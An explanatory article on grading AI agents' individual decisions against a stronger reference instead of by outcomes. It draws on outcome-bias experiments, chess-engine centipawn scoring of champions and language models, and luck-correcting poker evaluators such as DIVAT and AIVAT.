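# Grading AI agents' decisions against a stronger reference instead of by outcomes

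## Judging a decision apart from its result

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of choices, such as moves in a game, steps in a proof, or commands run to repair software. Developers grade agents to measure their ability and to train them. One way is to give an outcome reward, which scores only the final result, such as a win, a correct answer, or a working program. The other is to give each choice its own decision grade by comparing it with the judgement of a reference, which is something stronger than the agent, such as a chess engine or a more capable model.

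Grading decisions by their outcomes can give the opposite ranking to grading them by their odds. Consider a bet that wins $10 with a probability of 60% and loses $10 otherwise, so it gains $2 on average. A second bet has the odds reversed and loses $2 on average. If one gambler takes the first bet and loses, while another takes the second and wins, their outcome rewards are −10 and +10, but their decision grades, calculated from the odds, are +2 and −2. If each gambler plays once, the outcomes rank the two decisions in the wrong order 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and in the right order 36% of the time. In the remaining 48%, both gamblers win or both lose.

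The outcome reward measures what happened, and computing it only requires counting the money. The decision grade measures what the gambler could expect, so it is only as good as the odds used to calculate it. Those odds are known for a casino bet, but a reference has to supply them for a chess move or a line of code.

### Outcome bias

People let a decision's result affect how they grade the decision, even when they have all the relevant facts. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this in five experiments. In the first, 20 students read 15 short medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but the operation kills 8% of patients. Students rated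 the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. The experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

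The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the text revealed, so the third experiment used money and a fair roulette wheel. A man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the certain $200 higher when the gamble would have paid nothing (15.1) than when it would have paid (9.3).

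In the fifth experiment, the bias favored the worse decision. Each of 111 students imagined a partner who draws cards for both of them, with a red card paying $20. In one version, the partner draws first from a deck of unknown composition and then switches to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one. Yet when both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the partner decide for them and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

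These samples were small, but the main result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count, the scores were still 1.71 and 0.96.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey name two situations in which a judge should use them, and both are common with AI agents. In the first, the decision-maker knew things the judge does not, so a bad result hints at a bad reason for the decision. In the second, the odds are unknown and similar decisions lie ahead, so each result helps the judge estimate the odds.

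Language models can make a related mistake when they learn from their own history. Some agents write a short lesson after each run and read it before the next. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models 256 invented recurring jobs, each with two tools and a log showing that one tool was clearly more reliable. After the better tool had failed by chance, a model wrote a lesson from the failure, and a new session of the same model read the lesson and the whole log before choosing a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to 39.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Not every switch was an error, because most of the effect came from jobs where the log did not state that failures were independent, so a new failure could reasonably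 suggest that the tool was broken. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no harmful effect. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by the information available beforehand, the rate of choosing the worse tool after an unlucky failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%.

### The terms, on a dice game

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, has exact terms for judging a decision apart from its result. The definitions here follow *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field, and a dice game illustrates them. The player rolls one die, may re-roll it up to twice, and receives the final number in dollars.

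A state is a complete description of the situation, such as "showing 4, two re-rolls left". An action is a choice the player can make in that state, here to keep or to re-roll. A policy is the player's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one game. For example, the die shows 4, the player re-rolls, it shows 2, the player re-rolls again, and it shows 1. The outcome reward for that trajectory is $1.

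The value of a state, V, is the expected final result if a specified policy plays on from that state. Q is the expected final result of taking a particular action in that state and then following the policy. The advantage of an action is Q minus V, the amount by which the action changes the expected result.

In the state "showing 4, two re-rolls left", keeping is worth exactly $4. We can find the value of re-rolling by working backwards. The last re-roll is worth $3.50, the average of a die, so with one re-roll left the best player keeps a 4, 5 or 6 and re-rolls anything lower. The first re-roll is therefore worth (3.5 + 3.5 + 3.5 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = $4.25, and the best player re-rolls the 4. A cautious player, by comparison, keeps a 4 and never re-rolls twice.

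| Policy that plays on | Q of keeping | Q of re-rolling | V | Advantage of keeping | Advantage of re-rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best play | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Cautious play | 4.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 0 | −0.50 |

Under best play, the player who went home with $1 was right to re-roll both the 4 and the 2. But re-rolling the 4 is a mistake in the table's lower row. An advantage always depends on the policy assumed to play the remaining moves, so a grader that takes its values from a strong player grades the move as though a strong player will finish the game.

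### Why outcomes are slow to inform

Luck averages out over many games, though slowly. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent wins 52% of its games or only 50%. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The standard deviation of one game is then √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the standard error of the average over n games is 0.5/√n. For the gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors:

0.02 = 2 × 0.5/√n, so √n = 50 and n = 2,500.

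This calculation is lenient, because an agent that truly wins 52% of its games would meet that threshold only about half the time after 2,500 games. An 80% chance of meeting it requires about 4,900 games. If the developer is comparing two agents and has to estimate both win rates, each agent needs 5,000 games for the gap to reach two standard errors. Halving the gap quadruples the number of games needed in each case.

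Results on software tasks also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An unchanged agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models to always pick the most likely next word did not remove this spread. Two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or word fragments), then one continued with "Let me search" and ended in a broken program, while the other continued with "Let me check" and ended in a working one. With the typical spread, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 attempts per agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, on a single coding task, detecting a model upgrade takes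 about 21 attempts with each version, and telling apart different agents built on the same model takes roughly 39 to 113.

Outcomes have another weakness, which takes a great many games to overcome. A lost chess game of 40 moves yields one result for 40 decisions, and the result does not show which of them lost it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) considers the case where each later step preserves at most a fraction η (eta) of the statistical difference between a good and a bad earlier step. After k further steps, at most η^k of that difference is left, and Emadi derives that the number of outcomes needed to judge the early step grows at least in proportion to (1/η)^k.

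Suppose a piece of work is either on track or off track, with a 5% chance of switching at every step. Emadi's formula for such a chain gives η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. Judging a step ten places from the end then takes about eight times as many outcomes as judging the last step, and judging a step fifty places from the end takes about 38,000 times as many. Continuing the work many times from the same point gives only limited help, because the results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, however many results there are, they give no more information than ten independent ones.

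The argument depends on later steps blurring the effects of earlier errors. If they can neither repair nor mask an error, η can equal 1 and the signal need not fade with distance. Long tasks in which agents backtrack and fix their own mistakes look more like the 5% case. Decision grades avoid the problem by scoring each step directly. Developers can train a separate model, called a process reward model, to assign the scores.

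### What can serve as a reference

References differ in the reason for trusting them over the agent.

- An exact solver works through every possibility, as the sum for the dice game did. Its verdict is correct as long as it has the rules right, but only small or very regular problems allow it.
- An engine is a program built for one task, such as chess. It is stronger because it examines far more continuations than the agent does, and because its developers have tuned it for that task alone. Its scores are estimates.
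- A stronger model has usually had more parameters or more training. It need not be bigger, however. The teachers in Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, include specialists in one domain and earlier saved versions of the student itself, which can preserve skills that later training has damaged.
- The agent itself can serve, given more computing time. It knows nothing new, but it can look further ahead or try many continuations before settling on a judgement.
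- A judge with extra information sees something that the agent could not, such as the opponent's cards or the correct answer. This judge may be no cleverer than the agent. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) has a whole branch for models that teach themselves in this way, with solutions, demonstrations or feedback as the extra material.

A reference that has extra information needs some care, because Baron and Hershey's participants also had extra information, namely the result. A poker judge who can see the next card may mark a sensible fold as a blunder.

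### Four choices in every grader

With any reference, the designer of a grader must choose whether to grade decisions in states from the reference's own play or from the agent's. An agent trained only on expert games gets no practice in the positions its own mistakes produce. Grading the agent on the states it reaches itself (on-policy grading) provides that practice, but Zhang points out that the reference must then judge strange, error-filled situations, where its feedback can be unreliable.

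The designer also decides what the reference outputs. In the dice game, it could give the best action ("re-roll"), the value of each action (4.25 against 4.00), or probabilities (re-roll 90%, keep 10%). The best action is often the easiest to obtain, but it doesn't show how much a mistake loses. With two re-rolls left, keeping a 4 costs 25 cents and keeping a 1 costs $3.25, yet a grader given only the best action would count these errors equally. Probabilities show how strongly the reference favors an action, but not how much money depends on the choice.

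The grader then has to express the gap between agent and reference as a number. If the reference supplies best actions, the usual measure is the share of choices on which the two agree. If it supplies values, the usual measure is how much the agent's choices reduced the expected result, which in chess is called centipawn loss. If it supplies probabilities, the measure is often the logarithm of the reference's probability for the chosen action divided by the agent's. For example, if the reference gives re-rolling 90% and the agent gives it 60%, a re-roll scores ln(0.9/0.6) = +0.41, while keeping scores ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39. These measures can rank the same two agents differently. An agent that makes many 25-cent errors has a worse agreement rate than one that makes a single $3.25 error, but may still earn more.

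A mistaken reference does limited harm if its grades are only used to measure the agent, since the score is wrong but the agent plays as before. It does more harm in training, because the agent changes to suit the grade. If the reference were the cautious player in the table, the agent would learn to keep its 4 and would give up 25 cents each time the position arose.

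## Scoring moves with a game engine

A chess engine can score any legal position, so it can grade every move of a game. It gives scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +150 means the engine estimates that one side's advantage is worth about a pawn and a half. The engine calculates a score by looking ahead a certain number of plies (a ply is a single move by one side) and estimating how good the resulting positions are.

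### Centipawn loss

Grading a move takes two scores, one for the position before the move and one for the position after it, both from the mover's point of view. The drop from the first to the second is the centipawn loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, a study that trains language models to play chess, define it as

loss = max(0, E_before − E_after),

where E is the engine's score. The score before the move already assumes that the player will find the best move, so playing that move leaves it unchanged and any other move lowers it. In the terms of the dice game, centipawn loss is the advantage under best play with its sign reversed. Lichess, a chess website that grades its users' games with the engine Stockfish, says that from an engine's standpoint "good moves don't exist". In practice the score sometimes rises after a move, because the engine can now see one ply further.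 The formula counts such a rise as a loss of zero.

A forced checkmate has no set value in pawns, so the grader has to choose one. Zhang and colleagues count it as 1,000 centipawns and cap all other scores, which keeps one blunder from outweighing the rest of the game. In *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta ignore positions from the point where one side stays more than three pawns ahead for the rest of the game.

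The last step is to average the losses, giving equal weight either to each game or to each move. Suppose a model loses 100 centipawns per move in a 20-move game and 20 per move in an 80-move game. Its average loss is 60 centipawns per move if the games are weighted equally and 36 if the moves are. Zhang and colleagues report both averages.

### From centipawns to winning chances

Losing a pawn matters in a level game and hardly matters in one that is already won. Lichess therefore converts centipawns into the percentage chance of winning:

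Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

Two moves that each lose 100 centipawns then receive very different grades:

| Score before and after | Centipawn loss | Win% before and after | Points of Win% lost | Lichess accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +50 to −50 | 100 | 54.6 to 45.4 | 9.2 | 66% |
| +800 to +700 | 100 | 95.0 to 92.9 | 2.1 | 91% |

The last column uses a second Lichess formula to turn the points lost into an accuracy score for the move: 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354 × points lost) − 3.1669. Lichess grades a whole game by combining two kinds of average, which it has tuned to match what players feel their accuracy should be.

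Lichess converts centipawns to winning chances with a formula fitted to games between players with an Elo rating of about 2300. Elo ratings are calculated from game results, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. The formula therefore assumes that strong human players will finish the game. Weaker players would presumably fail to win with a lead of 700 centipawns more often.

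Backgammon players have a similar measure, the error rate, which engines such as GNU Backgammon calculate. Ismail (2022) points out in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* that traditional backgammon engines already choose moves by the probability of winning, so they avoid the problem with pawn units.

### Grading champions with a weaker engine

*Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) graded the fourteen classical world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, on their moves in title matches since 1886. The open-source engine Crafty searched 12 plies ahead in more than 37,000 positions. According to ChessBase's *The quality of play at the Candidates*, the analysis of each game starts at move 12, so it leaves out much of the opening, which players often know by heart. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss.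 Kramnik had the lowest loss in a single match, 0.0903 pawns per move against Garry Kasparov in 2000.

Crafty's rating was only about 2620, lower than that of many players it graded. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, argued that the study had measured which champion played most like Crafty. The same method would rank Crafty first among engines, and would tend to rank engines much stronger than Crafty lower the stronger they were. Riis also gave examples of great moves that Crafty marked down. Crafty deducted 0.41 pawns for Bobby Fischer's rook capture in a game against Bent Larsen, though it was the only clearly winning move. It deducted more than two pawns for a crushing bishop move by Kasparov against Nigel Short in 2001, which was not among its top twenty moves.

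ChessBase, the chess news site, printed Riis's review together with a letter in which Guid and Bratko defended the use of a weak engine with a small calculation. Suppose every position has one best move and ten inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p, the engine finds it with probability q, and each spreads its mistakes evenly over the other ten moves. The two agree if both find the best move or if both make the same mistake:

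agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / 10

With an engine that is right 70% of the time, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get agreement scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three scores are too low, but their order is correct, and the player who is exactly as strong as the engine gets no advantage.

In this model, an engine ranks the players correctly as long as it finds the best move more often than random choice would, which is once in eleven tries. A weak engine shrinks the gaps between players, here from 10 points to 6.7, so it needs more positions to tell them apart. The calculation also assumes that the engine and the players make their mistakes independently. Riis's example of Crafty grading itself breaks that assumption completely, because Crafty would agree with itself 100% of the time while finding the best move in only 70% of positions. A player whose style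 resembles the engine's would get a smaller advantage of the same kind.

Whether real players get much of that benefit has to be tested. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko summarize two later studies, from 2008 and 2011. They first ran Crafty at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz, whose scores differed clearly from the other champions', kept their relative ranks at every depth. Across 100 random samples of 500 positions, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. Guid and Bratko then used three stronger engines to grade these three players and a control group of more than 20,000 positions from the other champions. Every engine at every depth ranked Capablanca first, followed by the control group, Euwe and Steinitz.

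The rankings of players with similar scores were less stable. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at all depths, but the stronger Rybka 3 reversed that order. Fischer also scored much better under Rybka 3, as one would expect if Crafty had undervalued some of his moves. Regan and colleagues grant that the extreme cases seemed established, but they see no reason to treat the full ranking at depth 12 as definitive, because the ranking changed with depth.

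The scores depend heavily on the engine. For one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, ten programs searching 12 plies gave evaluations from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns. Deeper search at first tends to lower players' average losses, but later it can raise them, because an engine's score for a won position tends to keep growing as the search deepens. Guid and Bratko therefore advise fixing the depth, rather than the time, when comparing players. They also warn against taking the averages literally. An average loss only measures how far a player's choices differed from Crafty's on Crafty's own scale, so Kasparov's average of about 0.13 pawns does not mean, as some readers concluded, that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves.

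### Ranking players and correcting them

The same calculation shows why an engine that ranks players well may be unfit to teach them. Take the player who finds the best move 90% of the time and the engine that finds it 70% of the time. They disagree in 36.7% of positions:

- In 27% of positions, the player is right and the engine is wrong (0.9 × 0.3).
- In 7%, the engine is right and the player is wrong (0.1 × 0.7).
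- In the remaining 2.7%, they make different mistakes.

When the engine marks one of this player's moves as a mistake, the move is actually the best one about 74% of the time. If the player accepted every correction, their accuracy would drop from 90% to 70%. The scores still rank the three players correctly, because the engine's false corrections lower them all systematically.

A reference can rank players even if it scores some moves wrongly, as long as its errors average out over many positions and do not favor one player over another, but to correct a particular move it must be right about that move. The 0.41 pawns that Crafty deducted from Fischer barely affect an average over hundreds of moves, but a student who took Crafty's advice in that position would have learned a move that misses the win.

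A player can also be too strong for the reference. Ismail graded more than 200 million moves from games between engines by expected points lost per game, a measure that can go below zero. The five highest-scoring engines all had negative losses, with Stockfish's best version at −0.29. Ismail takes this as a sign that they are stronger than the engines that graded them. The usual centipawn formula would hide this because it counts every negative loss as zero.

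### Difficult positions and quiet ones

An engine can measure how much a move loses but not, as Lichess notes, how hard the best move was to find. Players therefore get better grades when they keep the game simple, or when they play on for a long time in a lopsided game, where most moves barely change the winning chances. A player can also earn a very high accuracy because the opponent blundered early and made the rest of the game easy.

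Guid and Bratko tried to correct for this by estimating how each champion would have done with the same mix of positions. They built a measure of each position's complexity and confirmed that champions erred more often in complex positions. Capablanca had faced unusually simple positions. Kramnik moved into first place when complexity was equal for everyone. The ranking of closely matched players also depended on the mix. For example, Kasparov would have come out ahead of Karpov if both had played the kind of games that the attacking player Mikhail Tal played.

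Counting how often a player chooses the engine's favorite move needs the same correction. In a position with only one sensible move, nearly everyone finds it. Such counts also ignore the size of an error, and a gap of 0.01 pawns may be the engine's own mistake. Regan and colleagues propose what they call context analysis, which looks at all the moves available. In Regan's version, the probability that a player chooses move i is

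p_i = p ^ exp((d_i / σ)^c),

where p is the probability of choosing the engine's favorite and d_i is the number of pawns by which move i falls short of it. The values of σ (sigma) and c describe the player. A smaller σ means that the player can tell apart moves of more nearly equal value, and a larger c means fewer big blunders. In each position, p takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

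For example, a player with a σ of 0.10 and a c of 0.5 might have three legal moves. If the second and third moves are 0.10 and 0.40 pawns worse than the best, the player chooses the three with probabilities of 65%, 31% and 4%. If they are 0.90 and 1.60 pawns worse, the same player chooses the best move 89% of the time. Adding up the best-move probabilities over a whole tournament gives the number of times a player of that skill is expected to match the engine's choice in those positions.

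This adjustment changes the assessment of Karpov's play at Montreal in 1979. He shared first place with Tal, yet his moves matched those of the engine Rybka 3 only 49.9% of the time, the lowest rate among the ten players. Regan fitted the model to 9,020 moves from world championship events since 2005, where the match rate was 57.5%. In the positions Karpov faced, the model predicts that players of that standard would match Rybka's moves only 51.1% of the time. His games were unusually unclear, and he played them at about world championship standard.

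One of Riis's arguments still holds after all these adjustments. In a position that is a draw with perfect play, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent, but the best choice against a human is the one most likely to provoke a mistake, which depends on the human. An engine scores moves as if something like itself will play both sides, so even a perfect engine could not measure a player's skill at choosing moves that provoke human mistakes.

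Ismail's figures for top grandmasters suggest that provoking errors from opponents is a real skill. Fischer's moves lost 0.75 points per game by the engine's standard, compared with 0.66 for Magnus Carlsen's. But the two players are level on a combined score that also counts game results. Ismail attributes this to Fischer's moves provoking more errors from his opponents. Weaker opposition could also explain it, because the grandmasters' scores are not adjusted for their opponents' ratings.

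### Ratings from move quality

Grading moves is attractive mainly because it provides more data than grading results. Regan (2012) notes in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that 50 games a year is a lot for a professional. Regan and colleagues estimate that an average game has about 25 usable decisions after they remove memorized openings and decided positions, so 50 games provide 1,250 decisions. If the decisions are independent, the random error in a player's average shrinks by a factor of five.

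Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used this idea to rate players. They fitted one parameter for sensitivity and one for consistency to large sets of tournament games by players at different Elo levels, and found that the parameters changed smoothly as Elo rose. This makes it possible to estimate a player's rating from the moves alone. They wanted the engine to be so much stronger than the best humans that it could serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide, a stricter demand than Guid and Bratko made.

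Ratings based on move quality can show whether players as a whole have improved. Elo can miss this because it compares players only with others in the same pool, so the ratings need not change if everyone improves together. Regan and Haworth compared move quality at the same Elo level across several decades and found little or no rating inflation. Ismail, by contrast, treats inflation since the 1970s as widely recognized.

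The computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot later used a strong engine to grade moves in more than two million positions from 26,000 games of world champions. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) reports that he used the grades to predict matches between players of different eras. He predicted, for example, that Carlsen would beat Vasily Smyslov, champion in 1957, by 57 to 43, which no one can check against a real result.

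### Grading language models

Researchers now grade language models the same way. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play Black against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn a model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. Stockfish 17 graded the moves at a depth of 20 plies, counting any forced mate as 1,000 centipawns. Kolasani and colleagues converted the scores to winning chances with Lichess's formula and called a drop of at least 10 points an inaccuracy, 20 a mistake and 30 a blunder.

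These thresholds are fairly lenient, corresponding to losses of about 110, 230 and 377 centipawns from a level position. Lichess describes losing 300 centipawns from a level position as a "major blunder", but here it is a 25-point loss and counts only as a mistake. Blunder rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the thresholds match.

The table gives the share of each model's moves in each class. "Low" and "medium" are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they show what the grades can distinguish.

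| Class of move | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini (low) | o4-mini (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's best move | 4.1% | 10.8% | 19.5% |
| Inaccuracies | 13.4% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Mistakes | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Blunders | 31.3% | 11.2% | 4.2% |

Game results fit the broad pattern. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half, o4-mini scored 70.9% against the random player at the low setting and 84.3% at the medium one. Kolasani and colleagues also played the stronger models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The best of these models, o3 at its low setting, reached an Elo of 758, compared with an average of 611 for Chess.com users.

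When Kolasani and colleagues added a list of the previous moves to the prompt, the blunder rate of o4-mini (low) fell from 11.2% to 1.6%, but its score rose only from 73.3% to 76.7%. Chance may explain part of this mismatch. With 30 games in each condition, a 3.4-point difference in score is well within the noise, while the blunder rate is calculated from every move in those games.

A model that is far ahead can also shuffle its pieces with almost no loss in winning chances, so its grades stay good while it fails to deliver checkmate. In a larger set of 74 games, o4-mini (low) drew more than half, and 28% of all its games reached the 100-move limit. Playing against a random opponent makes this worse, because the model soon reaches the kind of lopsided position that inflates accuracy.

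A model can also lose without playing a bad move. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its 30 games because it broke the instructions, for example by replying in a form the program could not read. Stockfish grades only the moves a model makes, so these failures appear in the results but not in the move grades. A developer who wants an agent that can finish a game would need to look at both.

Zhang and colleagues use an engine to train two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, as well as to test them. For each training position, Stockfish estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss after every legal move. The reward for a move was the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The model proposed a move eight times, and training favored the proposals that scored above the average of the eight. If all eight proposals are the same, their scores are equal and the comparison provides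 no training signal. To address this, the study uses verbalized action masking, the method it is named after. It removes the moves already tried from the list in the prompt and asks the model again, for up to four rounds, until the model names the engine's top choice.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 chess puzzles and in full games against a weakened Stockfish. Another copy of Stockfish graded the games at depth 20. Removing the tried moves improved both puzzle accuracy and average centipawn loss. The 3B model trained with this removal scored higher on the puzzles than the 7B model trained without it.

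Training on a fixed set of 100,000 positions gave better results on puzzles, while training on positions from the model's own games against an engine gave lower centipawn loss in full games. This fits the case for on-policy grading, since a full game tests a model on the positions its own moves produce.

The full-game results call for some caution. A model that fails three times to give a legal move forfeits the game, but its earlier moves keep their grades. A model could therefore have a low centipawn loss and still lose many games, and the study reports centipawn loss for the full games instead of wins. Stockfish also supplied both the training rewards and the final grades. Guid and Bratko defended imperfect graders on the assumption that player and grader err independently, but a model trained on Stockfish's scores may well share its mistakes. Stockfish would then grade those shared mistakes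 as good moves.

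## Separating skill from luck and hidden information

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so when the engine's score drops after a move, the cause is either the move or an error by the engine. In backgammon the dice also change the score, and in poker the players cannot see each other's cards. A grader for these games has to remove the effect of chance on the result and avoid penalizing players for not knowing what was hidden from them.

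### Subtracting the luck

Under best play, the earlier dice game with two re-rolls is worth $4.67 before the first roll. The player keeps a 5 or a 6 and re-rolls anything lower, because the first re-roll is worth $4.25. Suppose a player rolls a 5, re-rolls it, gets a 6 and keeps it.

| Event | Value before | Value after | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First roll shows 5 | 4.67 | 5.00 | +0.33 | Luck |
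| Player re-rolls the 5 | 5.00 | 4.25 | −0.75 | Decision |
| Second roll shows 6 | 4.25 | 6.00 | +1.75 | Luck |
| Player keeps the 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 | Decision |

The two rolls contributed $2.08 of luck. Subtracting that from the $6 result leaves $3.92, which is 75 cents less than the game was worth at the start. The two decision grades add up to the same 75 cents.

The two methods agree here because the reference's values are exact. If the values are wrong, the sum of the decision grades stays wrong however many games the player plays, but the luck-adjusted result is still right on average. For example, suppose the player rolls once, with no re-rolls, and the reference has its values backwards, so that it values a 1 at $6 and a 6 at $1. Its average value for a roll is $3.50. When the player rolls a 6, the reference counts $2.50 of bad luck and raises the result from $6 to $8.50. When the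 player rolls a 1, it counts $2.50 of good luck and lowers the result from $1 to −$1.50. The six possible adjusted results are −$1.50, $0.50, $2.50, $4.50, $6.50 and $8.50, and their average is $3.50, the true value of a roll.

The errors cancel because the correction averages zero whatever values the reference assigns, which makes the estimate unbiased. For each chance event, the grader takes the reference's average value over all possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities, and subtracts the value of the outcome that occurred. Over many games, the subtracted values have that same average. The backwards reference still doubles the spread of the results, so the grader needs four times as many games to reach the same precision, whereas a correct reference would give $3.50 every time.

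### DIVAT: a baseline for poker

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and all players share five more. The dealer turns up the shared cards in three stages: three cards (the flop), one (the turn) and one (the river). The players bet before the flop and after each stage. *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* (Billings and Kan, 2006) presents DIVAT, a grader for the two-player version with fixed bet sizes. It analyzes a finished hand one betting round at a time, with both players' cards known.

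DIVAT first gives each player's hand a strength from 0 to 1, based on how many of the possible opposing hands it beats. It then works out how two straightforward players would have bet those hands. On the flop, for example, they bet with a strength of at least 0.58 and raise with at least 0.825. On the river, they fold to a bet if their strength is below bet / (pot + bet), which is 0.20 for a bet of 2 into a pot of 8. Finally, DIVAT grades the round by the difference between the players' expected winnings under this baseline and under the betting that took place.

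Billings and Kan work through a hand between Alfred, who holds the ace and king of clubs, and Betty, who holds the seven and six of hearts. The flop brings a king, a five and a three. The baseline has each player put in one bet. Alfred instead checks and then raises after Betty bets, so each puts in two. Alfred wins 76.4% of the possible deals from here, so the extra bet from each player earns him 2 × 0.764 − 1 = +0.53 bets. On the turn, Betty calls with a hand that the baseline folds, which is worth another 0.73 bets to Alfred. Then the river gives her a straight, and he loses 11 bets on the hand. DIVAT deducts nothing for the river, because the baseline would have lost the same amount there. With 0.21 from the first round, Alfred's grade for the hand is +1.46. A more accurate version, which also simulates the later betting and is proven unbiased, gives +1.19.

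Billings and Kan tested DIVAT on a match between a program that always calls and one that always raises, which are equally skilled. After 100,000 games, one program was 2,600 bets ahead, but the difference measured with DIVAT was only about 90 bets. Across five kinds of match, DIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of 4.3 to 7.5. Showing with 95% confidence that one of their programs was better than another would take about 7,260 games by counting the money and about 1,200 with DIVAT. It would take about 870 games if every deal were replayed with the seats swapped, but human players would recognize the hands.

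Changing DIVAT's betting and folding thresholds made little difference to the totals. Billings and Kan compare the baseline to a crooked measuring stick, which can still show whether one object is longer than another.

### AIVAT: treating choices as dice rolls

Good poker players bluff at random with some of their weak hands, and sometimes a bluff happens to come when the opponent is weak too. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) removes this kind of luck as well as the luck of the deal. It requires the strategy of at least one player, meaning the probability of each action in each situation. A developer usually has this for the agent being tested.

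1. AIVAT replaces the chips won in a hand with an average over all the private cards the agent could have held, weighted by how likely the agent was to hold them and bet as it did. The opponent could not see those cards and so would have acted in the same way.
2. For every card dealt and every choice the agent made, AIVAT takes the average estimated value of all the possibilities and subtracts the estimated value of the one that occurred.
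3. It adds these corrections to the average from the first step.

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased extends the dice-game argument to hidden cards. It holds for any value function, meaning any rule that assigns a value to each situation. Burch and colleagues took theirs from a version of no-limit hold'em so simplified that most card situations were indistinguishable. Over a million hands, AIVAT still cut the standard deviation from 25.96 chips per hand to 8.10, while correcting only for the cards dealt cut it to 21.29. Since the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands as the uncorrected results.

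More accurate values give more precise results. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that computers can solve, near-perfect values removed 99.8% of the standard deviation. The reduction was only 48% to 75% when the opponent called or raised at random, because the values no longer matched the play. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), AIVAT reduced the variance even further for DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

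Adjusting for luck can reverse the apparent result of a match. The program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind (the minimum bet) per hand in chips, with a standard error of 88. The result became a win of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25, when adjusted for luck using AIVAT.

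Kim and Sandholm also show how much a poor reference can reduce precision. They did not have Pluribus's strategy, so they corrected only for the cards, using values learned from small samples of the hands. The standard error rose to 99, higher than with no adjustment. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain values lowered it to 75, although this can introduce bias.

The guarantee also requires the evaluator to fix the value function before seeing the results. The corrections average zero over all the hands that could occur, but not necessarily over the hands actually played. Someone who knows those hands can search for values whose corrections add up to almost anything. Kim and Sandholm did this deliberately with the Pluribus data. One set of values had all 14 players winning more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because winnings and losses must sum to zero. By choosing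 other values, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance both that a given player had won and that he had lost, and they could do this for every player.

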